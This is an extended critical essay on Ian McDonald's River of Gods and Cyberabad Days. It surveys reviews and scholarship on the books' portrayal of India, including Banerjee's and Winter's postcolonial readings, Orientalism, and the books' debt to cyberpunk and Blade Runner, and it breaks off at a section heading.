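# Critical and scholarly readings of Ian McDonald's River of Gods and Cyberabad Days

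## What happens in River of Gods and Cyberabad Days, and who has written about them?

*River of Gods* (2004) is a science fiction novel about India in 2047, and *Cyberabad Days* (2009) is a collection of seven stories set in the same future. Their author, Ian McDonald, was born in Manchester in 1960 and moved to Belfast when he was five. He lived there through the Troubles, the three decades of political violence in Northern Ireland, and came to see the place as a postcolonial society imposed on an older culture. He is best known for fiction about the futures of countries outside the West: Kenya in *Chaga* (1995, sold in the United States as *Evolution's Shore*), India in these two books, Brazil in *Brasyl* (2007) and Turkey in *The Dervish House* (2010).

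Simon & Schuster published *River of Gods* in Britain in 2004. It won the British Science Fiction Association's award for the best novel of that year and was nominated for the Hugo and the Arthur C. Clarke Award in 2005. Pyr published the American edition in March 2006 and *Cyberabad Days* in February 2009. One of the seven stories in *Cyberabad Days*, "The Djinn's Wife", had already won the 2007 Hugo for best novelette. The criticism contains small errors on these points. Vector's 2009 review of *Cyberabad Days*, for instance, attributes the Hugo to a different story, "The Little Goddess".

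### The India of 2047

The novel's events cluster around 15 August 2047, the hundredth anniversary of Indian independence. India has broken up into about a dozen states, and the action is set mainly in Bharat. Its capital is Varanasi, a pilgrimage city on the Ganges where devout Hindus go to die and be cremated beside the river. The monsoon has failed, and three years of drought have nearly emptied the river. Awadh, the state upriver, ruled from Delhi, is building a dam across what is left while its troops gather for war. Downstream, the Bengalis of Bangla are towing an Antarctic iceberg towards the Bay of Bengal, hoping to restart the rains.

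Society has changed too. Parents' preference for sons has left far more men than women. Rich families buy genetically engineered children, called Brahmins after the priestly class of Hindu tradition, who age at half the normal rate and live twice as long. Much else would be familiar from 2004. In his review *River of Gods*, Danny Yee (2006) listed the nationalist street protests, the old slums beside gleaming new cities, and the Western backpackers who still come for the usual reasons.

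Aeais, McDonald's spelling of "AIs", are everywhere in this world. Bharat's favourite soap opera, *Town & Country*, has aeais among its stars. Robots collect debts, and one gangster in the novel dreads the ones that drop on debtors from the sky. Armies send swarms of robots into battle.

The law grades aeais by level and bans any above 2.5. Gary Whitehouse, in Green Man Review's *Ian McDonald's River of Gods*, explains level 2.5 as the point at which a machine can seem human 75 percent of the time. Other accounts say the law bans aeais that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. Gautham Shenoy (2016), in *What'll India look like in 2047?*, puts the ceiling at Level 3 instead. He may have been thinking of the Generation Three aeais, the most advanced in the novel. Mark Teppo, reviewing the book for the online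 magazine Strange Horizons, describes these as minds spread across the global network and rated at more than twenty thousand times the human baseline.

The restrictions, called the Hamilton Acts, come from the United States, which presses other countries to adopt them. In India, police known as Krishna Cops enforce them by destroying any aeai they find above the legal level. The official word for this is "excommunication", which in the Catholic Church means expulsion from the community of believers.

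### The characters whom critics discuss

McDonald tells *River of Gods* through nine or ten characters in turn, including a stand-up comedian who inherits part of a power company and a reporter eager for a big story. Critics most often discuss a smaller group of these characters.

Mr Nandha, a Krishna Cop in Varanasi, hunts illegal aeais with the help of his own, which are named after Hindu deities such as Ganesha and Kali. He carries a "god gun" that works on people as well as machines. Thomas Lull is an American scientist who built Alterre, a simulation of evolution on Earth. He opposed the new limits on artificial intelligence, apparently lost, and now lives in hiding in a village on the south Indian coast. There he meets Aj, a girl looking for her biological parents. She can tell strangers their pasts and futures, and she once halts an army of robots by raising her hand. Lull goes with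 her to protect her. Meanwhile, inside an asteroid, American astronauts have found an object older than the solar system, and it has produced pictures of four living people. Three of them are Lull, Aj and Nandha. The fourth is Lull's former student and lover, whom the American authorities send to India to find him.

The other half of the plot is political. Shaheen Badoor Khan, a Muslim, is private secretary to the prime minister of Bharat and her most trusted adviser. He becomes involved with Tal, a set designer for *Town & Country*. Tal is a nute, a person whom surgeons have made neither male nor female, and nutes use the pronoun "yt". The involvement gives Khan's enemies what they need to ruin him. The chief beneficiary is N. K. Jivanjee (critics spell the name in several ways), a Hindu nationalist leader who parades through the country on an enormous chariot and feeds damaging information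 to the press. An assassin kills the prime minister, her government falls, and mobs in Varanasi turn on Muslims and on people like Tal.

### How the stories relate to the novel

McDonald had published six of the seven stories in *Cyberabad Days* separately, from 2005 onwards, and wrote the last and longest, "Vishnu at the Cat Circus", for the book. The stories run in rough chronological order, from before the novel to after it. In "Sanjeev and Robotwallah" a village boy falls in with teenagers who steer combat robots by remote control while India breaks up into separate states. "Kyle Meets the River" follows an American boy whose father has come to help build one of the new states. In "An Eligible Boy" the men of Delhi, who outnumber the women four to one, compete for wives. In "The Little Goddess" priests choose a Nepalese girl as a living goddess, and she must find another role when she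 reaches puberty. In "The Djinn's Wife" a woman marries an aeai. The reviewer in Fantasy Literature's *Cyberabad Days by Ian McDonald* valued that story for giving political reasons for the ban. Vector's reviewer liked "The Dust Assassin" least.

The same reviewer points out that none of the main characters lives in Bharat, so the stories show the future from places and positions that the novel leaves out. The narrator of "Vishnu at the Cat Circus", an ageing Brahmin with a gift for seeing how things connect, gives the fullest account of this future in either book, including what happened after the novel ends. A critic who wants to know how McDonald's history turns out therefore has to read both books. Ordinary readers don't have to, and Dan Hartland, reviewing the collection for Strange Horizons, thought it could stand entirely on its own.

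### Orientalism, exoticism and postcolonial criticism

Much of the argument about the books is over whether McDonald, a writer from Belfast, portrays India fairly, and critics use three terms to discuss this.

Edward Said used the word "Orientalism", the title of his 1978 book, for Western habits of portraying the East as exotic, backward or unchanging. He held that such portraits helped to make colonial rule look natural, whatever their creators intended. A standard example is Rudyard Kipling's *Kim* (1901), about an Irish soldier's orphan who grows up in Lahore and becomes a spy for the British. Kipling plainly loved India, but his narrator keeps explaining people's conduct by what "Orientals" are like, and no major character wants the British gone. This is awkward for McDonald, who described *River of Gods* as his "science-fictional equivalent" of *Kim*, a description that GamesRadar's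 *River Of Gods* quotes with approval.

*Exoticism* means presenting another culture for its strangeness, to please outsiders. It is easy to overlook because it can be entirely admiring. "The Djinn's Wife" has all the elements of exoticism: a beautiful woman, Delhi, and a lover named after the spirits of Muslim folklore. McDonald also hides the storyteller's identity until the final page, which Vector's reviewer read as playing with the idea of India as "exotic", a place where outlandish tales happen. Readers could fairly ask of the whole collection whether a writer can play with that idea without also benefiting from it.

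*Postcolonial criticism* is the study of literature in light of colonial rule and its after-effects. Postcolonial critics look at who speaks in a book, who is spoken for, and what the author assumes about both. A postcolonial critic reading E. M. Forster's *A Passage to India* (1924), for example, would credit Forster with showing the limits of British rule in India, and ask why he presents so much of the country as a mystery that English visitors fail to solve.

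### The reviews, 2004 to 2009

Reviewers were the first to write about the novel, and most were enthusiastic. Nick Gevers (2004), in his *Locus* review, *River of Gods*, thought it would probably rank as McDonald's finest work. The novelist Christopher Priest praised it in the *Guardian* but warned readers that it was difficult: "it is not a page-turner book; it is a turn-page-back book". Adam Roberts (2005) reviewed it for *The New York Review of Science Fiction*, also under the title *River of Gods*. Pyr's American edition had a page of praise from the *Washington Post*, the *San Francisco Chronicle* and a dozen other places. Pyr chose the quotations, so although they are good evidence that the book was widely reviewed, they don't reliably show how evenly reviewers judged it. The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer, who also admired the book, cautioned that its slow pace and lack of explanation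 called for patience at the start.

These reviewers mostly asked whether the novel worked, and they treated its setting as a novelty. Hartland recalled in 2009 that nearly every published review had dwelt on the setting. One early online notice, *River of Gods, by Ian McDonald*, opens by suggesting that because India is "already a pretty alien location for many Western readers", moving it into the future might be too much. Another, *River of Gods, Ian McDonald*, describes the novel as the more globally aware science fiction its reviewer had been calling for. Teppo and Whitehouse both tried to explain why India in particular suits a story about artificial minds, and both pointed to its religions. Teppo called the book "a Bollywood novel".

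Two reviewers judged the portrayal of India more directly. Pradeep Sebastian, the critic for the Indian newspaper *The Hindu*, admitted that he had passed the book over several times because he expected "one more lightweight take on India by a foreigner". The blog post *India's National Newspaper on the River* reports that he ended up ranking it above every other thriller set in India. Yee, in January 2006, found the science fiction stale and the Indian material a further layer of cliché, and he advised readers to skip the book. Though short and published on a personal website, his review is the clearest early statement of a charge that scholars later took seriously.

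Reviews of *Cyberabad Days* followed in 2009. Vector's reviewer asked what the stories added to a novel as thorough as *River of Gods*, and decided that they added a great deal. The fantasy writer Holly Phillips, in *cyberabad days by ian mcdonald*, admired the depth of most of the stories and was a little disappointed by "Kyle Meets the River", though she allowed that a superficial story might suit a tourist's-eye view. Hartland reviewed the collection together with two books by Vandana Singh, a science fiction writer who grew up in New Delhi, and used the pairing to ask how fiction from India differs from McDonald's, which he called "about, but not of, India".

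### The scholars, 2010 to 2016

Suparno Banerjee took his first two degrees in English at Visva-Bharati University in India, then moved to the United States. He finished a doctorate at Louisiana State University in 2010 and has taught at Texas State University since that year, according to his *Texas State Vita*. *Other tomorrows* (Banerjee, 2010) is mainly about science fiction that Indian authors write in English, such as that of Amitav Ghosh, Ruchir Joshi and Singh. Banerjee asks what such fiction does for a national literature, much of which is about the colonial past. He also wants to know how Western writers picture India's future and where they differ from Indian writers, so he discusses McDonald, the American novelist Roger Zelazny and others for comparison, and he judges the Western writers severely as a group.

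Two years later, Jerome Winter published *Epistemic Polyverses and the Subaltern* (2012) in *Science Fiction Studies*. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Riverside, in 2015, for *Nostalgia for Infinity*, a dissertation on space opera and globalisation. In the article, Winter reads *River of Gods* together with McDonald's Kenyan novel and leaves *Cyberabad Days* aside. He takes the term "subaltern" from the theorist Gayatri Spivak, who uses it for people so excluded from power that others always speak for them. Winter asks whether McDonald can attack the economic dominance of rich countries, and support the development of poor ones, without becoming another outsider who speaks for the powerless.

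The article appeared in the *Special Issue on SF and Globalization*. In his introduction to the issue, David Higgins (2012) calls McDonald "an Irish author", while Banerjee calls him Northern Irish and most reviewers call him British. The labels matter more than they might for another writer, because a critic can place McDonald partly on the colonised side of history by stressing Belfast, but not by stressing Britain.

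Banerjee returned to McDonald in November 2016, this time writing entirely about the two books. His article, *Crossing the Border* (Banerjee, 2016), is the only one of five in *Science Fiction Studies*' *Special Issue on Indian SF* (2016) about an author from outside India. Banerjee asks what a writer needs in order to represent a culture that is not his own. He also examines how far such a writer should rely on "native informants", the members of a culture whom outsiders treat as the authority on it. He draws on Shameem Black and Peter Heehs, two theorists of cross-cultural writing, and is much kinder to McDonald than his dissertation was to Western writers in general.

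## Do the books resist Western stereotypes of India or repeat them?

Suparno Banerjee has answered this question twice, six years apart. In the abstract of his 2010 dissertation, he says that some Western science fiction writers try to understand India's social complexity, but that "most of the time they impose the Western stereotypes of the Orient". He doesn't say there whether McDonald or Zelazny is an exception. He concludes that science fiction by Indians writing in English can best project the country's future "in an authentic manner", because it can combine Indian and Western influences without the Western bias.

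A verdict on Western science fiction in general could easily be right about Zelazny and wrong about McDonald, because they treat India so differently. Zelazny's *Lord of Light* (1967) takes place on another planet, where the crew of a spaceship from Earth use their machines to pose as Hindu gods and rule everyone else. The novel uses many Hindu names but depicts hardly anything of India itself. An essay on Scroll.in points out that when it was published, Westerners associated India with yoga, Gandhi and spirituality, not with religious extremism. McDonald's India has a cabinet, an opposition party, a power company and a soap opera.

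Banerjee uses "authentic" to claim that Indian writers are free of a particular distortion. He can't mean that they are untouched by the West, since he praises Indian science fiction for being culturally hybrid, and Vandana Singh, one of his main examples, lives in Massachusetts. Even if Indian writers as a group are free of the distortion, that is weak evidence about any one book, because both Indian and foreign writers can write careful or careless novels.

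### Winter on speaking for the subaltern

Jerome Winter focuses more on money and power than on stereotypes. In the abstract of his 2012 article, he says McDonald shows how nationalist struggles in Africa, Asia and South America, which claim to resist foreign power, end up supporting transnational capitalism. He draws on world-systems theory, which treats the world as a single economy in which rich core countries profit from poorer ones. On that view, independence changes less than people hope, because the new state still needs the same loans and foreign contractors. Winter doesn't discuss "Kyle Meets the River", but Kyle's father, an American consultant to one of the new states, is a good example.

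This puts McDonald in an awkward position, because he looks naive if he supports movements that mostly benefit foreign capital, and if he doesn't support them, he is a Westerner telling poor countries that their independence isn't worth having. Winter answers that McDonald criticises neoimperialism (control of poor countries by economic means, without formal empire) while giving "strategic support" to decolonisation and development.

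Winter then turns to the subaltern. Spivak's best-known example is sati, the burning of Hindu widows on their husbands' funeral pyres, which the British banned in Bengal in 1829. British officials said they were rescuing the widows, while Indian defenders of the custom said the widows wanted to die. Spivak looked for the widows' own views in the records of this dispute and found men on both sides speaking for them. Her observation doesn't imply that the ban was wrong. Winter calls the problem "the benevolent violence of being spoken for" and says McDonald tries to disclaim it to open a space where the subaltern can speak.

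A novelist can hardly disclaim it, since he makes up every word his characters say. David Higgins, the editor who introduced the article, summarises Winter's solution as a kind of "strategic essentialism", another of Spivak's terms. Essentialism is the belief that all members of a group share a fixed nature. Spivak thinks this is false, but in the 1980s she allowed that people might act as if it were true for a limited political purpose, as long as they were open about that purpose. She was writing about historians of India who described a "peasant consciousness", as though peasants had all thought alike. Without some such simplification, the historians could hardly have written a history in which peasants acted for themselves. Spivak later complained that people were using her phrase to justify ordinary essentialism.

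Higgins reports the argument that McDonald's science fiction is an allegory of today's global economy and gives subaltern experience a chance to be expressed. An allegory needs character types, and *River of Gods* has many, such as the Hindu nationalist on his chariot, the loyal Muslim civil servant and the gangster in debt.

We doubt that the defence works as well for McDonald as for the historians. They simplified in order to correct accounts that had left peasants out, and other historians could check their work against the records. Readers can't check a novel set in 2047 that way, and many of McDonald's readers already have the stereotypes in mind. It is also unclear who in the novel counts as subaltern, since most of its viewpoint characters have money, rank or education. Shiv, the gangster, comes closest, as does Tal once mobs take to the streets.

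Higgins says that Winter stresses the limits of McDonald's "own partial perspective" and the dangers of "a reductive cultural tourism". A tourist in this sense enjoys another culture, mistakes a few sights for the whole, and goes home. McDonald would accept part of this description. In *From Dune to Cyberabad*, a 2009 column for the newspaper *Business Standard*, the Indian critic Nilanjana Roy reported that he had travelled in India over several years and still considered himself a tourist there. Roy did not hold this against him.

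### Banerjee's second verdict

In the abstract of his 2016 *Science Fiction Studies* article, Banerjee argues that the two books depart from the Orientalism of mainstream Western science fiction. He says that, "despite its flaws", McDonald's "empathetic approach" suits an age of globalisation.

Banerjee relies on two theorists, Said and Black. Critics in Said's tradition tend to assume that novelists who write about foreigners will reveal the anxieties of their own society. Black disagrees in *Fiction Across Borders*, arguing that some contemporary novelists portray people unlike themselves without stereotyping or idealising them. She calls their work "border-crossing" fiction, a term Banerjee borrows. One of Black's examples is Amitav Ghosh, whom Banerjee's dissertation had treated as an Indian writer on India. Ghosh fits both descriptions, because an Indian novelist who writes about people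 of another class or region also crosses a border. He and McDonald therefore differ partly in how distant they are from the people they portray.

Peter Heehs, a historian who works in India, made a related objection in "Shades of Orientalism" (2003), that Said had treated very different kinds of European writing on the East as if they were all the same. Heehs distinguished six styles of writing about India, including romantic and nationalist ones. If he is right, a critic can't condemn a book merely because a Westerner wrote it about the East, but must say what kind of Western book it is.

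Banerjee adds that a writer needs a deep understanding of the culture, but warns that "overdependence" on native informants can lead to "fallacious expectations". He may mean that a novelist who consults a few Indians will assume their experience holds for the whole country. Or he may mean that readers expect too much of anyone born in India. If so, the warning counts against his earlier conclusion, which came close to treating Indian authorship as a guarantee.

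Banerjee's standard changed between 2010 and 2016. In 2010 he asked who could portray India's future most authentically, and a foreigner was bound to do badly on that test. In 2016 he asks whether a foreigner has portrayed it with understanding and sympathy. The books were the same, since both were out before he finished the dissertation. His view of Western science fiction as a whole didn't change much either, because in 2016 he still calls its Orientalism "prevalent". The two verdicts are strictly compatible, since he can hold that most Western writers impose stereotypes and that McDonald mostly doesn't.

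The second test is fairer, but sympathy can't be enough to pass it, since Kipling had plenty of sympathy for India. Black's condition, that the writer should neither stereotype nor idealise, is stricter, and we have to look at specific details in the books to apply it.

### What Indian readers objected to

The sharpest criticism in the Indian press came from a review of *Cyberabad Days* in the news magazine *Outlook*. The reviewer says that robots and artificial intelligence collide with auto-rickshaws, slums, arranged marriages "and every other cliche of Indian life" in the stories. He or she calls McDonald a storyteller, not an expert, and says McDonald isn't much bothered about getting facts and names right. The review concludes that readers who can't live with that are "not invited to the party".

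This is a serious charge, even though the reviewer admires McDonald's imagination and calls him a poet of his genre. If an author can get away with being careless about a real country, that suggests he doesn't expect its inhabitants to be his main readers. The review gives no examples of the mistakes, but Roy gives one. McDonald writes of "fields of dhal", which is a little like writing of fields of porridge, and she suggests "fields of masoor" (red lentils) would have been more accurate. She calls the original phrase a *gora* mistake, one that a white person would make, and considers it minor beside an "incredibly recognisable" future India.

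Kriti's *River of Gods by Ian McDonald* (2012), an entry in an online reading log, makes a more detailed complaint. It recommends the book as science fiction but finds its India unsettling. The slang, the names and the way people behave are "almost right", which makes the errors stand out more, and Kriti would have preferred either more research or less. Kriti also objects that McDonald uses Hindi for ordinary things such as an alley, needlessly sending readers to the glossary, and that caste plays too large a part for 2047. Kriti was disturbed by a Bharat in which people hate Muslims and a Hindu fundamentalist party threatens to take over, because this didn't match Kriti's experience of India.

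The complaint about Hindi seems right to us. Using a foreign word for an alley adds flavour but no information about alleys, which is a minor form of exoticism. Events have undermined the complaint about politics. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party had already led India's government from 1998 to 2004, and in 2014 it won a parliamentary majority on its own. If McDonald had relied on Kriti as his informant, he would have toned down one of the book's better predictions.

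Other Indian readers reached the opposite conclusion about the research. Shenoy, "speaking as an Indian", vouched for McDonald's knowledge of the country's culture and philosophies, and pointed to the Sanskrit titles of the novel's parts. The *Times of India*, as quoted in *India's National Newspaper on the River*, called the book "not bad for a firang", or foreigner. The Indians who have written about the books disagree, so asking an Indian cannot settle the matter, which is perhaps the best support for Banerjee's warning.

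### Brahmins, nutes and bridegrooms

The charge of cliché is harder to assess than the charge of error, because arranged marriages and slums are clichés about India that also exist there. A novel set in Varanasi would be strange without them, so how McDonald uses them matters more than whether he includes them.

Dan Hartland argues in his Strange Horizons review that McDonald's future grows out of existing cultures rather than replacing them, and his main example is the Brahmins. The joke in giving the old priestly name to engineered children depends on knowing something about caste, and it makes a point about class: money now buys the kind of superiority that people once claimed by birth. Being a Brahmin also has drawbacks. Gizmodo's *"Cyberabad Days" Blasts Into India's High Tech Future* describes a generation of young men "grotesquely lodged in the bodies of 9-year-olds".

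Critics differ over how the nutes relate to hijras, South Asia's long-established third gender. Roy says that hijras "transform into" nutes, and Gizmodo also describes the new gender as growing partly out of the old one. Hartland notes that in the books *hijra* is an insult that bigots use against nutes. His description is more useful, because McDonald gives his unpleasant characters the lazy assumption that an Indian who has given up being male or female must be a kind of hijra.

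McDonald treats marriage in a similar way. In "An Eligible Boy" the men have the beauty treatments and wait by the phone for women to call back. Hartland compares this to a beauty pageant combined with an auction. The cause is the preference for sons. Roy mentions that the Indian writer Manjula Padmanabhan built her novel *Escape* on the same problem, imagining a country that exterminates its women, though some readers might take McDonald's use of it for another Western cliché.

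Danny Yee complained early on that "surprisingly little has changed" by 2047, and an unchanging East is exactly the stereotype Said objected to. The street protests and the backpackers do seem to have survived intact. But caste, gender and marriage have changed, for reasons that come from within Indian society, and this is the best answer to Yee's complaint. McDonald resists the stereotype when he imagines changes like these, but repeats it when he puts in Hindi for colour.

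Readers don't always notice the difference. Mark Teppo, an admirer of the novel also writing in Strange Horizons, praised India's "ready acceptance of supernatural beings". Irenees' *Happy Birthday, India!*, an admiring notice on a peace-studies website, praised the country's "phantasmagoric sense of divinity". A reviewer on the blog Weighing A Pig was franker in 2016, crediting McDonald with respect and a great deal of research but saying he had taught them little about India: "My preconceptions were reinforced, that's about it." McDonald can't control what readers bring to the novel, but if a well-disposed reader can finish nearly six hundred pages with every preconception intact, its resistance to stereotypes is weak.

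### The comparison with *Kim*

McDonald invited suspicion when he compared *River of Gods* to *Kim*, but he seems to have been thinking mainly of scale. In the sentence GamesRadar quotes, he went on to describe "a wide-scale book set in India". Kipling's hero travels across northern India and meets all sorts of people, and McDonald wanted the same breadth.

*Kim* and *River of Gods* are far apart politically. Said admired *Kim*, but his chief complaint was that its hero never has to choose between the Indians he loves and the empire he spies for, because Kipling saw no conflict between them. McDonald does see one, and Indians in his novel resent foreign pressure, including the American campaign against advanced aeais. Six of his nine viewpoint characters are Indians with ambitions of their own, whereas Kipling's most capable Indians work for the British secret service.

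River of Gods relies on a Western expert in a way that would fit Kipling's India, and this ought to worry McDonald's defenders. An American scientist comes to India, in Shenoy's summary, "in search of a man who can explain all this", and the man is another American, Thomas Lull, who lives in a village on the coast. Indians in the novel govern, scheme and hunt aeais, but everyone needs Lull's expertise.

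### "Kyle Meets the River"

Hartland defends McDonald differently, based on a single story. He called McDonald's novels "about, but not of, India", by which he meant that McDonald writes largely Western science fiction for largely Western readers. He also says that *Cyberabad Days* "simply uses India to achieve its aims". But he thinks McDonald knows how presumptuous this is, and that this self-awareness protects the book from the charge of appropriation, meaning taking another people's culture for one's own purposes.

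Hartland's evidence is "Kyle Meets the River". Kyle, the consultant's son, lives among other foreigners and sees the country properly only when he goes out to the Ganges. He realises that "nothing" there "connected to any part of his world", but he also finds it "very very cool". Hartland concludes that Kyle remains a tourist and an interloper, and that McDonald is admitting to being one too. Peter Young, reviewing the collection in *Big Sky* in 2013, was reminded that "alien" had an older meaning before science fiction took it over, and in this story that meaning applies to the American.

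This reading of the story is persuasive, because McDonald shows the tourist's excitement in a way that lets readers see how little the boy understands. It works less well as a defence of the collection. One weakness is that admitting to a tourist's view of India doesn't excuse it, and "very very cool" is a clear expression of exoticism.

The second, more serious weakness is that McDonald least needs defending over Kyle, a Western boy imagined by a Western writer. In "The Little Goddess" he writes in the first person as a Nepalese girl whom priests have declared divine, and in "Vishnu at the Cat Circus" as an elderly Indian. Neither narrator shares Kyle's bewilderment. Both explain their world with complete confidence, which McDonald can justify only by getting things right. He mostly does so with the Brahmins and the nutes, and Hartland's remarks on those are a better defence than his remarks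 on Kyle.

Gizmodo's reviewer tried another argument. The reviewer admitted to some unease about "an Irish guy who knows India only as a tourist", and compared it with the reaction to *Slumdog Millionaire*, the 2008 film about Mumbai by the British director Danny Boyle. But women write about men, the reviewer went on, and Ismail Merchant, an Indian, produced some of the most memorable films about the white British. (The same review describes the Nepalese goddess as Tibetan, so McDonald isn't the only one who makes *gora* mistakes.)

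The comparison with Merchant overlooks how many other portrayals each audience knew. Audiences for his films had seen hundreds of others in which the British portrayed themselves, so any mistakes he made hardly mattered. In 2009 most Western readers of science fiction had no other future India to compare with McDonald's. In *Rich and Dazzling*, the blogger couchtomoon (2015) offers these readers the sensible rule that, however respectful it seems, this "cannot be the book to define India", though the rule is much easier to follow if there are other books.

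That was Roy's main concern. She began her column by imagining a historian who knows humanity only from a library of science fiction and concludes that most space explorers are white men and that any Indian on board is probably the doctor. McDonald had said in interviews that he wanted to shift the genre towards the developing world, and that writers who live there ought to lead the change. Roy agreed, but she knew that explicitly Indian science fiction sold less well abroad than stories in a recognisably Western setting, and that the novelist Anil Menon was advising Indian authors to write for readers at home. She hoped that McDonald's success would open the doors of foreign publishers "a crack wider", and thought this would take several writers like him.

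McDonald's success could also have made it harder for Indian writers to get published, since a publisher who already has a successful novel about future India, by an author Western readers know, may see no need for another. Banerjee's dissertation, as cited in Meera and Gaana's *A History of the Future*, gives some reason for concern. It observes that Indians are only a small proportion of the writers in anthologies of postcolonial science fiction, much of which comes from the United States and Canada. This suggests that his 2010 preference for Indian writers was partly about who gets published, and what he says in favour of McDonald in 2016 does not remove that concern.

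However, Roy does not think writers should write only about their own countries. She points out that early in the twentieth century, the Bengali writer Premendra Mitra imagined monstrous ants destroying the cities of Peru, Venezuela and Ecuador, in a story with both Bengali and Latin American narrators. By writing about India and Brazil, she says, McDonald "is returning a very old compliment".

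## What do the books take from cyberpunk, and what do they change?

William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) is the novel most critics have in mind when they call a book cyberpunk. Its hero, Case, steals data for a living by connecting his brain to cyberspace, where people see the world's computer networks as a landscape of light. When he cheats his employers, they damage his nerves so that he can no longer connect, and he drifts into petty crime in Chiba, Japan. A stranger pays for a cure in return for one more job. Case learns that he is working for Wintermute, an artificial intelligence that wants to escape the legal limits on its mind.

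The science fiction editor Lawrence Person, in *Notes Toward a Postcyberpunk Manifesto* (1998), described typical cyberpunk characters as "marginalized, alienated loners" in grim futures full of computers and altered bodies. But he thought cyberpunk's lasting contribution was its method. Instead of following the old rule of altering one thing about the world and seeing what followed, cyberpunk writers altered everything at once and left readers to work out the society from how characters used their clothes, furniture and gadgets.

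McDonald uses this method throughout both books. The reviewer for Irenees admired his "info-dumping", while Dan Hartland, in Strange Horizons, says McDonald "does not pause to explain". Both descriptions are fair, because McDonald supplies many details but leaves most of the explaining to a glossary.

According to Person, postcyberpunk writers keep cyberpunk's method but drop its loner protagonists. Their characters have jobs and families, and try to live within their society or improve it, whereas cyberpunk characters try to topple or exploit it. The futures they imagine are often more hopeful and funnier. To illustrate the change, Person cites a leather-clad criminal with a gun in his skull, whom Neal Stephenson kills on page 37 of *The Diamond Age* (1995). Person also lists McDonald's earlier novel *Necroville* as postcyberpunk, six years before McDonald published a book about India. Darren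 Jorgensen, in *What and Why was Postcyberpunk?*, credits Person with coining the word. He adds that the shift can't be explained only by a new generation of writers, since technology had changed as well.

By this definition most of the characters in *River of Gods* are postcyberpunk. Khan advises a prime minister, Tal designs sets for a soap opera, and Mr Nandha comes home from hunting aeais to an unhappy wife. The exception is the gangster Shiv, who does dirty work for richer people, much as Case does. The plot fits the definition less well, because drought, war and mob violence make the novel darker than most of the futures Person had in mind. Person himself called his definitions "ham-handed". The Indian technology site FactorDaily considered the labels cyberpunk, post-cyberpunk and thriller before settling for "a good science fiction novel".

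### Krishna Cops, Turing police and blade runners

Reviewers have mostly compared the Krishna Cops with Rick Deckard, the hero of *Blade Runner*, Ridley Scott's 1982 film of a novel by Philip K. Dick. Deckard is a Los Angeles policeman who hunts replicants, artificial people banned from Earth. Irenees calls the Krishna Cops blade runners, and the early online notice *River of Gods, by Ian McDonald* describes Nandha as "a sort of Bangalore Blade Runner". Nandha works in Varanasi, hundreds of miles north of Bangalore. The notice may mention Bangalore because it was the Indian city that Western readers associated with computers in 2004.

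Neither reviewer takes the comparison further, but the works support it in some ways. Deckard's superiors call killing a replicant "retirement" and Nandha's call destroying an aeai "excommunication", official terms that both avoid mentioning death. Nandha's marriage is unhappy, and Deckard has a miserable wife in Dick's novel, though he lives alone in the film.

The most important difference between Deckard and Nandha is what they hunt. Replicants have faces, fear death and have only four years to live. The last one Deckard hunts, Roy Batty, saves Deckard's life moments before he dies, and by then most viewers sympathize with Batty. Most of Nandha's targets are programs that readers barely get to know, which makes them hard to grieve for. *River of Gods* comes closest to *Blade Runner* when Nandha's hunt leads him to Aj. Like Rachael, the replicant Deckard falls in love with, Aj does not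 know at first what she is.

The Turing police in *Neuromancer* are a closer match for the Krishna Cops' job, though this comparison rests on the two novels alone. They enforce a limit on machine intelligence and hunt machines that try to exceed it, partly by arresting the people who help them. Three of them arrest Case for conspiring to augment an artificial intelligence, and Wintermute kills them. Wintermute murders and manipulates people throughout the book, so Gibson hardly presents it as a victim, but his plot depends on its getting free, and it does.

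McDonald changes how the hunter is portrayed and whose rules he enforces. Gibson's Turing police appear briefly and are seen from outside, as an obstacle, whereas Nandha is a main character who explains why he thinks his work is necessary. McDonald also includes Thomas Lull, who opposed the limits, so the reader can sympathize with both sides. The Turing police act under international treaties and Deckard acts for his own city, but Nandha enforces restrictions that the United States has pressed on his country. This raises a colonial question that Gibson and Scott didn't face, and McDonald could raise it only by moving the hunter out of the West.

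### Gibson's Japan and McDonald's India

Cyberpunk writers did set stories in Asia, however, and critics have called many of these stories techno-Orientalist. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan, whose cars and electronics they were buying, would overtake them. David Morley and Kevin Robins introduced the term "techno-Orientalism" in a 1995 book to describe how Westerners came to picture the Japanese as unfeeling and machine-like. Asia, which Orientalists had portrayed as alien because it was stuck in the past, now seemed alien because it had reached the future too early. In *Technologizing Orientalism*, David Roh, Betsy Huang and Greta Niu use the term for any portrayal of Asians as having far too little or far too much technology.

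Gibson's Japan is the standard example. Much of the early part of *Neuromancer* takes place in Chiba, but Case drinks in a bar for foreigners where a customer could go a week without hearing two words of Japanese. The novel uses the city for neon, black-market clinics and menace, and the people who live there are mostly background. Gibson later wrote that Tokyo had been his "handiest prop shop" for as long as he had been writing. Roh and colleagues think it would be too simple to dismiss him for this. In their collection, Julie Ha Tran argues that he is self-aware about this habit in later novels.

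India became part of this picture when American companies began moving service jobs there. Roh and colleagues compare the image of the Indian call-centre worker, who adopts a Western name and imitates American speech, to a replicant passing for human. Leslie Fernandez (2023), in *Asiandroid*, reverses the usual argument that Westerners describe Asians as robotic. She says science fiction writers have also given their robots and AIs the traits that Orientalists gave to Asians. Her argument raises a problem for *River of Gods*, whose most powerful aeai calls itself Brahman, after the ultimate reality in Hindu philosophy, and so combines the mysterious machine with the mysterious East.

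In other respects McDonald avoids the pattern. His Indian characters are jealous, ambitious, funny and frightened, not interchangeable labour. Most of his viewpoint characters are Indian, and Varanasi is their home, whereas Case ends up in Chiba as a foreigner. McDonald also doesn't treat India's success as a threat. Outlook's reviewer noted that Bharat's encryption industry has overtaken California's in *Cyberabad Days*, a detail that a techno-Orientalist would have made the plot. Banerjee's favourable 2016 verdict therefore holds for this newer Orientalism too, at least for the human characters.

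The decorative details are harder to defend. Yee complained that McDonald describes technologies with no significant role in the story and that the scenes of Indian culture are "largely decorative", which is close to what Gibson admitted about Tokyo. Many admirers also praised the books in terms that a critic of techno-Orientalism should object to. Roh and colleagues say cyberpunk writers were fascinated by a Japan of "futuristic innovation and ancient mystique". *Techno Tradition*, a review of *Cyberabad Days* in the Indian magazine Open, promises "a world of extreme tech and ancient tradition", and Gizmodo draws much the same contrast. Almost every country combines old customs with new machines, but reviewers rarely mention it when the country is their own. The Indian magazine's use of the contrast supports Roh and colleagues' view that Asians as well as Westerners produce techno-Orientalist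 images.

### A Western form in an Indian setting?

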